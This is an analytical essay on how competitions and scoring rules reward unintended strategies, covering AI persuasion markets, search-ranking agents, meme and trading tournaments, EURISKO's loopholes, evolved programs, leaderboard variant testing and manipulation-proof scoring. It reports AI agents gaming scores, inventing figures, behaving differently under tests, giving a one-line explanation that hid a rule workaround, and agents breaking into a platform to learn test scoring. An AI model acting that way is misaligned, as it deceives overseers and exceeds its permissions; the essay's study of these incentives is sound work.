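GPT-4o flagged messages by answering one question about each. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source. This counted a trained model's post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the article reported at least 78, but not false statements without numbers. The sales question was much vaguer: whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive business practices. El and Zou also counted populist slogans. The share of Qwen's speeches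 containing them rose from 26.7% to 29.9% with text feedback, but a slogan isn't necessarily dishonest.

People checked 20 examples for each question and agreed with GPT-4o on 18, except on the question about encouraging unsafe acts, where they agreed on 16. Half of these examples were positive, compared with only 1–2% of sales pitches. Ten clean examples are too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% of clean pitches, and that error rate could account for most of the positives among sales pitches.

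With 1,024 test items per market, many of the changes involve only a few messages. Llama's flagged sales pitches went from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's flagged social media posts went from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts became more popular.

Even in Qwen's case, the invented numbers can't explain most of the gain in win rate. Training added them to about 3.1% of posts. If all those posts had won every comparison instead of half, the overall win rate would have risen by 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by 7.5. Audience preference for the numbers also can't fully explain their spread, because choosing the better of two messages can't do much more than double a rare habit, and this one nearly tripled. Perhaps the model learned a more dramatic and specific style that appealed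 to the audience, and the disinformation was mostly a side effect.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of short biographies, the trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language rose by an average of 18% to 19% in relative terms, but disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. In sales, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.8% of comparisons while its misrepresentation rate stayed at about 1.2%, so models can learn to win over an audience without becoming noticeably less honest.

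The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. In 925 choices between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56% of the time. This doesn't show that false claims persuaded them, since very few of the pitches contained any.

### Copied documents and cluttered code

Website owners who compete for search rankings also have a reason to write for the score. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) simulated this competition with four or five agents that rewrote a document for 30 rounds to rank higher for a search query. The agents in each contest ran on the same small model with different personas. They saw earlier documents and rankings, but not the ranking formula.

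The agents imitated the winners, sometimes word for word. With five agents running on Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the documents still differed from each other at the end. Three crowd workers judged whether the top-ranked documents were valid text, stuffed with keywords or spam. In the five-agent contests, quality fell slightly over the rounds. In the four-agent contests, an average of 2.3 to 2.7 of the three workers judged the winning document valid, with no clear trend. Students in an earlier contest scored lower, at 2.05 to 2.15.

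Rewriting a text 30 times might lower its quality a little even without a ranking, so a version with no competition would be a useful control. Copying doesn't seem to cause the drop in quality. When the researchers told agents not to copy, the documents were more varied, but their quality was slightly lower in most rounds.

These agents competed through prompts alone. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) instead trained agents on the rankings. A model writes several versions of a document, the search formula ranks them, and training makes the model more likely to write the top version and less likely to write the bottom one. In one variant, the training examples come from simulated contests, so the agent also learns to respond to rivals. The trained agents consistently beat agents that had only a prompt, even under search formulas they hadn't trained on.

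All the formulas in that experiment measure how well a text matches a query, and none measures factual accuracy. If a true sentence and a false one match a query equally well, the training rewards them equally. It favors false sentences only if they match queries better.

The programming tournament CodeClash did not score tidiness. Yang and colleagues found that the agents kept adding files at an almost constant rate through all 15 rounds, whereas in projects run by people, the number of files usually levels off once the structure is in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, GPT-5 created 21 and o3 fewer than five. About 18 of Claude's files and 15 of GPT-5's were throwaways that the agent never used after the round in which it made them.

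Those three models had the three highest ratings, so a model could rank high without keeping its files tidy. Careful reasoning wasn't essential either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating in BattleSnake, one of the six games, even though in 46% of its rounds there it made unsupported claims about why it had lost. The clutter may have little to do with competition, since files were the agents' only memory between rounds and the same models might be just as messy when working alone.

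### A tournament where harmful conduct lost

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrary evidence. In each round of its simulation, an agent reads about a real viral event, chooses a meme and posts it to an online community to earn karma, a score based on upvotes and downvotes. Some of the memes are harmful, including ones that use slurs, mock disabilities, call for violence or present false claims about public figures as fact. The experiment is therefore only partly about honesty.

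Ten models then competed in a tournament where they could see each other's karma. The last column is similar to a Sharpe ratio, calculated from each round's gains, so a higher number means steadier earnings.

| Model | Final karma | Harmful picks | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% | 2.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% | 2.44 |
| Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% | 0.72 |
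| Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% | 0.59 |
| Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% | 0.27 |

The three models with the fewest harmful picks took the top three places, and the two with the most took the bottom two. In these standings, the correlation between harmless picks and karma is 0.88, higher than the 0.55 the paper reports.

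#### How much the removal penalty explains

A meme posted to the right community earns 6b karma, where b is a popularity value that the researchers assigned to it. A harmful post has a 30% chance of removal, in which case it earns nothing and costs the agent 4b. Its expected value is:

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

An equally popular harmless meme earns 6b, twice as much. Harmful memes were slightly more popular, so for a typical event the best harmful option was worth 53% of the best harmless one. Without removals, it would have been worth about 5% more on average, but still less in 39 of the 98 events. Since the researchers chose the removal penalty, the simulation can't show that harmful content loses money on real platforms. If harmful memes were more than twice as popular as harmless ones, they would earn more even with a 30% removal rate.

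The penalty also doesn't explain the whole ranking. Sakib and colleagues estimated what each agent would have earned if its harmful picks had done as well as its own high-quality harmless ones. Nine of the ten would have finished with more karma. Gemma3-27B would have gained 25,048 karma, about 60% of its gap to the winner, but would still have finished more than 11,000 behind third place. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the models, or from luck.

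Runs where models played alone give much weaker support for the claim that harmful conduct loses. Across 20 of these runs, the correlation between harmless picks and returns is only about 0.05 when calculated from the published figures, but the paper reports 0.37. In one run, Gemma3-12B chose harmful memes 90% of the time and had the third-highest return of all. The claim therefore rests mainly on the payoff formula and one tournament.

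The greater variation in harmful agents' earnings also follows from the formula, because a single harmful post can earn 6b or lose 4b. Unlike leverage, this risk does little to help an agent win a tournament. A harmful post that stays up earns only about 5% more than the best harmless one, so even a very lucky agent can get only slightly ahead.

#### Why the agents did it anyway

Sakib and colleagues also separately tested some of the elements that the debate prompt had combined. With three models, neither asking for as much karma as possible nor using threatening language increased harmful picks. But a rule that eliminated agents below a karma target raised harmful picks from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when worded calmly. The threat of removal may therefore have mattered more in the debates than the zero-sum framing, though debating and posting memes are quite different tasks.

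The models could recognize harm. When they saw 92 memes outside the market, they called 81 of them harmful. Under pressure in the market, they mentioned harm or risk for only 49 of the same memes. Someone monitoring the agents by reading their stated reasoning would have had less warning just when their behavior got worse.

The removal penalty didn't deter the agents much either. Raising the removal rate to 50% and telling the agents about it didn't reduce how often they chose harmful memes. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without a removal. Part of that gap arises because the agents that posted the most harmful memes also had more removals.

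Agents can keep doing something that loses points if they misjudge what earns them. But choosing harmful memes would become less common if people copied the winners, since the top three entrants chose them 22% of the time, compared with an average of 46% across all ten.

### When dishonesty pays

Suppose a dishonest act gains g points if nobody catches it and loses L points if somebody does. If p is the probability of getting caught, the act raises the average score when:

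p < g / (g + L)

The same formula applies to harmful posts. In MemeEconomy, the best harmful meme scored about 280 points more than the best harmless one if it stayed up, and about 9,230 fewer if moderators removed it. Posting the harmful meme would have had the higher expected score only if the removal rate had been below 3%.

In El and Zou's markets, the audience had no way to catch a false claim, so any claim that attracted votes was worth making. Real customers may discover that a product isn't what the seller described, but this affects the ranking only if refunds or lost repeat sales reduce the score before the contest ends. The harm from cluttered code is also delayed, and 15 rounds may be too few for it to show up.

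Disqualification is a weaker penalty when only first place wins a prize. Suppose an honest entrant has a 10% chance of winning and an undetected lie would raise it to 25%. If the organizer catches and disqualifies half of the liars, a liar still wins 12.5% of the time, so lying remains the better strategy. A fine or a ban from future contests could make honesty the better choice.

The gain must also be large enough to make up for differences in ability. Claude Opus 4.7's savings on refunds in Vending-Bench Arena were too small to do that.

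## Winning through bugs, loopholes and the scoring system

A gap in the rules or a fault in the software sometimes lets an entrant win a tournament without being good at the task. A loophole is a strategy that the rules allow but the organizer didn't foresee. A bug is a fault that makes the contest's software behave in a way its programmers didn't intend. Interference means tampering with the scoring or stopping other entrants from competing properly. One trick can be more than one of these, such as when a legal move crashes a rival's program.

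Competition is an effective way to find such tricks because many entrants are searching and only one has to succeed. Suppose each of 100 entrants independently has a 1% chance of finding a trick that guarantees first place. In about 63% of tournaments, at least one entrant will find the trick, and the winner will have used it. People who copy winners will therefore copy the trick far more often than its 1% frequency among entrants would suggest.

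### The fleet that nobody expected

Using a program to search further raises the chance of finding a trick. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. He had never played the game, and his program EURISKO had largely designed his fleet. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on spaceships, under rules that filled more than 100 pages. Most battles needed little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

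Lenat describes the method in *EURISKO* (1983). The program started with a fleet of 20 large ships and changed the design. It then simulated a battle between two versions and tried to work out a general rule from the differences between winner and loser. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), it ran about 10,000 battles. Each morning Lenat deleted the rules that looked wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

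The game's designers had used their own computer model to conclude that about 20 huge ships were best, and most entrants built something similar. EURISKO designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost 15 ships, less than a sixth of its fleet, while the enemy lost 5, a quarter of theirs. After five exchanges, the enemy had no ships left and EURISKO still had about 45.

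Outnumbering the enemy is ordinary strategy, but EURISKO's design also exploited details of the rules. When enemy fire hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The fleet also included one tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile for any normal enemy ship to hit. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if he were losing, he could leave only this ship in the front line, withdraw and repair the others, and then start the battle again. He could repeat this until he was winning. His opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

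All of this was legal. Lenat himself called the discoveries loopholes and thought that few of them would apply to a real navy.

People found loopholes in the game too. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981. Housman (1982) wrote in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of new rules, that "rocks" had won the first year's tournaments, not sleek "Star Destroyers," and that many players used robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots. He considered missiles the biggest problem because they weighed nothing and a one-ton turret never ran out of them. Some games lasted more than 400 turns, long enough for a turret firing three missiles a turn to use 1,200, which by Housman's figures should have weighed at least 30 tons.

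The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and, as Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again with nearly the opposite fleet, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armor. Many of its earlier designs were now illegal or useless, but the general lesson of choosing values just short of the extreme still worked. EURISKO knew very little about war, but its second win suggests that it was good at searching a rulebook for weaknesses and hadn't just been lucky with one set of loopholes. The organizers said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he didn't enter again.

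### Crashing an opponent and tampering with the score

EURISKO's rules for making discoveries also competed with each other, and the program scored each rule by how valuable it had been. Johnson reports that one rule did nothing useful but kept raising its score by finding the most valuable new concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolved programs, describes one that won games by crashing its opponents. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row against each other on an infinite board. One entry, a neural network evolved through repeated selection, encoded moves in a way that let it choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by immediately making such a move. The other programs enlarged their stored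 boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

A program that stores every square of a board 100,000 squares on each side needs 10 gigabytes at one byte per square, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. The distant move was legal because the board was infinite, and it worked only because the opponents' programs had this flaw. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have kept playing, with an advantage because its rival had wasted a move. The trick won many games, but it isn't clear that the program won the whole competition.

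Tampering with the scoring may not improve an entrant's rank. In another case in the collection, researchers scored evolved programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks, leaving them tied.

Checking for a trick can also favor entrants that hide it. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to recognize them and stop copying during the test. When Ofria switched to random inputs, some programs used their faster method only part of the time. A program that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterward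 it still copied itself faster than rivals that never used it.

Language models can also target the scoring system. In July 2026, according to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test would score them, though the test was an evaluation rather than a tournament.

### Surfing on boxes

Rivals can sometimes defeat a trick without the organizer's help. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents learned by playing hide-and-seek against each other in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place during the preparation time they had before the seekers could move.

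Next, the seekers started dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort. Packt Hub explains that agents moved by applying a force to themselves, so an agent standing on a box could grab it and move them both. The OpenAI team called this "box surfing" and, according to Quanta Magazine, had not expected it.

Box surfing would be impossible in a real room, but the simulator's rules allowed it. Other tricks were closer to exploiting bugs. Some hiders used the way the simulator handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the play area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle. OpenAI described some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported."

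In the last of the six stages, the hiders locked every box and ramp before the seekers could move, which stopped the surfing without OpenAI having to repair anything. But the hiders could find this defense only because one existed and they had many more games in which to discover it. If the tournament had ended one stage earlier, the surfers would have come out ahead.

The arena's design also affected which tricks the agents found. The agents reached all six stages in versions with randomly placed walls. Without walls they reached four at most, so they never got as far as surfing.

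OpenAI tested agents from each stage on other tasks. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first on one memory task. But on tasks that involved manipulating objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the surfers and the agents that learned to stop them.

### Three holds in a row

A language model can find a loophole by reading the rules, without thousands of practice games. Nof1 reported an example in 2025 from its tests for Alpha Arena. In one version of the harness, a temporary rule limited the test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to three "hold" actions in a row. The model could also choose an action that set a new trading plan, and it had a one-line field to explain its thinking.

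After three holds, the model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. The model then set a trading plan, gave a neutral explanation for the change and went back to holding. The plan counted as a different action, so the model could keep holding without breaking the wording of the rule.

Holding may well have been the right decision. In the live contest, Claude held one bitcoin position through 443 consecutive evaluations. A limit of three holds in a row would have forced it to do something else about 110 times, and if each of those had been a trade, the fees would have been large. The trick could have saved money, but the model used it in a trial of the harness and didn't win a contest with it.

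The difference between the model's explanation and its reasoning matters more than the extra holds. A supervisor who read only the one-line field would have seen an ordinary change of plan. Nof1 described a single episode with one model, so we can't tell how common this is.

### When a simulator pays for skill that isn't real

An entrant in a simulated contest can benefit from the software's faults without looking for them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts an experiment in which a researcher named Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a ship. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They used so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing.

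Trading simulators have less dramatic faults that can also change a ranking. The simulator that Barton and colleagues used ignored slippage, which most benefits an entrant that makes many small gains. Suppose an entrant earns 0.03% of its account per trade before costs and makes 1,000 trades. With free execution, it gains 35%. If fees and price movements cost 0.10% per trade, it loses half its money. A contest with free execution would still rank it above a patient trader who made 20%.

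The software also left out funding, a regular payment between traders who bet on a rise and those who bet on a fall. Funding keeps the price of a perpetual future close to the price of the coin. In Nof1's published example from October 19, 2025, the bitcoin rate was 0.00083% an hour. At that rate, an agent that held a bet on a rise worth ten times its capital for 17 days would pay about 3.4% of its account. About 78% of the trades that agents opened on Barton and colleagues' platform were bets on a rise, so the agents' simulated results were probably a little too good.

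Late liquidation changes the spread of results more than the average. Take an entrant that buys a coin with 20 times leverage and sells if the price rises by 5%, which doubles its money. Suppose that a real exchange would liquidate the position after a fall of 2.5%, and a simulator only after a fall of 4.6%. If the price moves at random and there are no fees, the results are:

| Venue | Chance of doubling the money | Loss if liquidated | Average gain |
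|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Simulator | 48% | 92% | 0% |

The simulator doesn't help the average entrant, because the larger losses cancel out the extra wins. But it improves the odds for an entrant that needs to double its money to take first place, giving it almost an even chance. A contest with one prize would therefore reward high leverage more in this simulator than on the real exchange.

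The agents lost money despite these faults. Recalculating their results with a uniform fee of 0.055% each time an agent opened or closed a position gives a loss of $217,000 in about seven weeks. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. Training agents on such a simulator would require more care, because the training would reward habits that make money only in the simulator.

### Publishing the best of many variants

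Developers can also exploit the scoring system, as the Southampton team did with its helpers. Singh and colleagues object that Chatbot Arena lets developers test variants privately and publish only the best one, which inflates scores. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the effect is small and soon disappears.

If the variants are equally good, the whole gain is luck, and its average size is:

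expected gain = c × e

Here e is the standard deviation of the errors in the scores, and the multiplier c grows slowly with the number of variants.

The size of e depends on the number of votes. When two models are evenly matched, one extra rating point raises the chance of winning a vote by about 0.144 percentage points. After 3,000 votes, the observed win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Dividing 0.91 by 0.144 gives an e of about 6.3 rating points. After 1,000 votes, e is about 11.

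| Equally good variants | c | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Arena's own estimate of the gain is about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Ties probably explain some of the difference, since they make real votes less noisy than the table's calculation assumes.

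Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but they describe the results inconsistently. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. More variants can't produce a smaller expected gain under the same conditions. By the formula, the standard deviation would have to be 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The objection is reasonable, because luck alone can't produce gains this large after a few thousand votes.

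Arena is also right to dismiss the 17-point gap between two identical copies of one model as normal noise. The copies' margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average.

#### Luck and real differences

In practice, a developer's variants differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points. With 10 variants, the highest score is about 34 points above the average variant's true rating. Real differences account for 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80%, of that gain, and luck accounts for the remaining 7 points.

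Fresh votes after release gradually remove the 7 points but leave the rest, which is larger. Arena sees that larger part as a benefit because the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model. But the best model by this measure is the one most popular with the people who vote on the site. If they like long or flattering answers, private testing helps a developer find the variant that gives such answers.

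Private testing can also change how developers compare with each other. If a rival submits only one variant, a developer whose variants are 10 points worse on average can test 10 of them and still expect to finish 24 points ahead. The published model really would be more popular than the rival's, by about 17 points on average. The ranking would therefore put the two models in the right order, but it could mislead readers about which developer generally makes better ones.

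The luck fades faster when fewer of the votes from private testing still count. If a score combines 3,000 of those votes with 2,000 cast after the release, 60% of the original luck remains. If a developer had tested more than 10 models at the same time, Arena planned to mark its model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. By then, many people will already have read that the model came first.

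#### Who gets to test

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favored companies knew they could test many variants. They counted 27 Meta variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the one for image tasks, but found no private tests by academic laboratories. Arena answers that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for. It adds that it helped Cohere, where several of its critics work, test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

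Even if everyone has the same right to test, large companies benefit more because they can afford to build more variants. Each variant also brings in users' questions, which the developer can train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, they collected more than three times as many questions.

The size of the benefit from that data is still disputed. In Singh and colleagues' training experiment, more Arena data doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much the extra data would change people's votes.

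## How changes to the scoring rule change what wins

An organizer who dislikes what a tournament rewards can change the scoring rule. The new rule usually discourages the old behavior, but it also gives entrants a reason to look for whatever it measures badly. Fund managers, for example, have had decades to look for weaknesses in the Sharpe ratio, which investors have used to rank them since the 1960s.

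### Steady gains and a hidden crash

The Sharpe ratio divides average return by volatility, so doubling every bet leaves it unchanged. Ranking agents by this ratio therefore gives no advantage to larger bets, but it does favor strategies whose losses are too rare to show up in the record.

Suppose an entrant gains 0.5% in 99% of periods and loses 60% in the other 1%. It loses 0.105% per period on average. But in about 82% of 20-period contests, the large loss never occurs, and the entrant gains about 10.5% with no volatility, which makes its Sharpe ratio infinite.

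A competent rival gains 1% per period on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. If the organizer ranks the two agents by final balance, the rival finishes ahead about 70% of the time. Ranking them by Sharpe ratio instead lowers that to about 18%.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which strategies maximize the Sharpe ratio without any skill. The best fixed strategy sells insurance against extreme price moves, which brings in regular premiums but occasionally causes a very large loss. They describe a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. Part of its method seems to have been selling insurance against a fall in US stocks, and the Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

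Very good results can also lower the Sharpe ratio. An entrant with returns of 1%, 1%, 1% and 5% has a ratio of 1.15, but could raise it to 2.9 by cutting the 5% return to 2%. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knew which half of the firms in an industry would do better. A fund with one such analyst per industry would never have had a losing year between 1981 and 1999, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26 because its gains varied in size.

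Most AI trading contests don't offer options, the usual way to sell this kind of insurance, but an entrant can get nearly the same pattern of gains and losses by doubling its bet after every loss. If it starts by betting 0.5% of its account on a fair coin and stops after one win or seven straight losses, it gains 0.5% in 127 cases out of 128 and loses 63.5% in the remaining one.

### Why past returns can't identify skill

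*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how general the problem is, using the example of a manager called Oz who starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% probability happens during the year. The contracts bring in about $11 million, and he puts all the money into Treasury bills at 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund has grown by 15.5%. If it does, the fund is almost empty. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time are more than $19 million.

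Their theorem covers any record of returns above a benchmark. If a skilled manager would end with X times the benchmark's result, an unskilled one with access to fairly priced bets can copy the same record, period by period, with probability 1/X. An attempt to copy a manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years succeeds 74% of the time. Ignoring fees, an entrant with no skill could have matched Qwen3-Max's winning gain of 22.3% in Alpha Arena with probability 1/1.223, or 82%.

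Deferring the manager's pay doesn't solve the problem, and neither does making the manager invest in the fund. Penalties fail too, because the manager has to put up a deposit to guarantee payment, and a skilled manager could have invested that money instead. Foster and Young calculate that any penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers who care only about average earnings would also deter skilled managers. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the version published in 2010, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on their return histories alone, and that reforms need transparency about positions and strategies.

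A tournament organizer can usually see every order, so someone who reads the order log will notice an entrant that doubles its position after each loss, even if the crash never comes.

Statistical tests that allow for hidden crash risk require a lot of evidence. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) reasons that unskilled managers only match the market on average, so at most one in 20 of them can turn $1 into $20 relative to the market. An entrant would therefore have to multiply its money twentyfold, relative to the market, to pass at the usual 5% level. The winner of a six-way contest would have to multiply it 120-fold, because the best of six is more likely to have been lucky. Even Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, fails if it is treated as the best of 500 stocks. Applying hypothetical leverage to the record restores much of the test's lost sensitivity,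 but a contest of a few weeks is still far too short to show skill this way.

### A measure that is harder to manipulate

In 2007 Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a replacement for the Sharpe ratio, called the manipulation-proof performance measure. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula as:

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) Σ ((1 + r_t)/(1 + r_ft))^(1 − ρ) ]

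The sum runs over all T periods, r_t is the entrant's return in period t, r_ft is the risk-free return in that period, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The organizer chooses ρ, which sets how heavily the score counts losses, and researchers usually use a value between 2 and 4. Θ is the yearly return above the risk-free rate that a riskless investment would need to be as good as the entrant's record.

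Every increase in a return raises Θ, so throwing away gains lowers the score. Large losses count for more than equally large gains, so extra leverage eventually lowers it too. Under the Sharpe ratio, an entrant who gets lucky early can protect the ratio by holding cash. Θ removes this strategy because it treats each period separately.

If ρ is 3 and the risk-free rate is zero, the crash strategy's long-run score is −2.1% per period, compared with about +0.6% for the competent rival. But the formula can only use losses that have happened. In a 20-period record without a crash, every return is 0.5%, so the crash strategy scores 0.5%, the same as an entrant that really earns 0.5% without risk. The rival would finish ahead in about 63% of contests, far more than under the Sharpe ratio but slightly fewer than under a plain ranking by final balance.

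Rácz also describes the *doubt ratio*, a warning sign that Brown and other researchers derived from the measure in 2010. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one, so it is very high for records that look too smooth. Of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a ratio above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those. The crash strategy's ratio is infinite until the crash, so this test would catch it. But an entrant that knew about the test could lower the ratio by adding random trades. With a standard deviation of 1% per period, the ratio falls to about 101, below the 150 threshold.

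### Why honest forecasts lose when only first place pays

In forecasting contests, organizers can completely remove the reward for gambling, though this has a drawback. A forecaster states a probability y that an event will happen. Under the quadratic rule, the score is 1 − (y − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 80% expects a score of 0.84 from saying 80% and 0.83 from saying 90%. Rules that give forecasters their highest expected score for stating what they believe are called proper scoring rules.

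Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts if each forecaster is paid according to the score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show that exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning if only the highest score wins a prize. For example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

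The winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, predicted the results of college basketball games and also modeled what his competitors would submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Adding more questions doesn't necessarily restore the incentive to report honestly. Suppose 100 independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, and nine forecasters report 80% for all of them. A tenth who does the same has a 10% chance of winning the prize. If the tenth reports 82% instead, they win whenever at least 82 of the events happen, which has a 36% chance. The exaggeration barely reduces accuracy but more than triples the chance of winning. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) calls it folklore that a large number of events weakens the incentive to misreport, and describes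 a case in which forecasters still misreport in equilibrium when there are many events.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can make honesty strictly the best policy for every forecaster. They solve this with a lottery in which better forecasts give a higher chance of winning.

The organizer starts by giving each of the n forecasters an equal chance, 1/n. After the event, it calculates everyone's score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1. It then compares each forecaster's score, R, with the average score of the others:

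chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the others)

These chances always add up to 1, and the organizer draws the winner according to them. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so the only way to improve the chance of winning is to improve the expected value of R. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasting is the best way to do that.

In the two-person example, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. With several events, the organizer averages each forecaster's chances across them. Under this version, called ELF, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, even if the events are related, and the most accurate forecaster always has the best chance of winning.

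That best chance can't exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. The second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the events have to be independent, and forecasters must believe that the outcome of one event gives no information about the others. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) objects that elections and sports tournaments aren't independent in this way. Prices in a trading contest aren't independent either.

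I-ELF also needs many more events than adding up scores does. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster has a 52% chance of winning each event's lottery, so an organizer needs about 1,700 events to pick the better one with 95% confidence. Adding up the scores of honest forecasts would take about 45 events.

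*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proposes a compromise in which the organizer still draws the winner at random, but the chance of winning grows exponentially with the total score. Going from 10 to 1,000 entrants raises the number of events required about threefold, compared with about 300-fold under ELF. But honesty is only approximately the best policy under this rule, and entrants may waste effort modeling each other.

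A lottery could help in trading contests too. Witkowski and colleagues note that if the chance of winning is proportional to the final balance, entrants will try to maximize their average balance. They would then have no reason to make bets that lose money on average, but they could still stake everything on one risky bet if the odds were in their favor. No AI trading contest seems to have tried a lottery.

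### How Metaculus pays forecasting bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the best-documented tournaments for AI forecasters. In its main tournament of spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers ran 111 of the bots and competed for shares of $50,000, which Metaculus does not award by lottery.

On each question, a bot earns a *peer score*, which compares its accuracy with that of the other forecasters. Only the forecast standing at one set time counts, so a bot gains nothing by updating constantly. Metaculus adds up the scores across questions, and bots with a total below zero win nothing. The rest share the prize money in proportion to the square of their totals. In an example from *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 earn 76%, 19% and 5% of the pool.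 According to *New tournament scoring trade offs decisions*, Metaculus also considered making shares proportional to the totals themselves, which would have given 57%, 29% and 14%.

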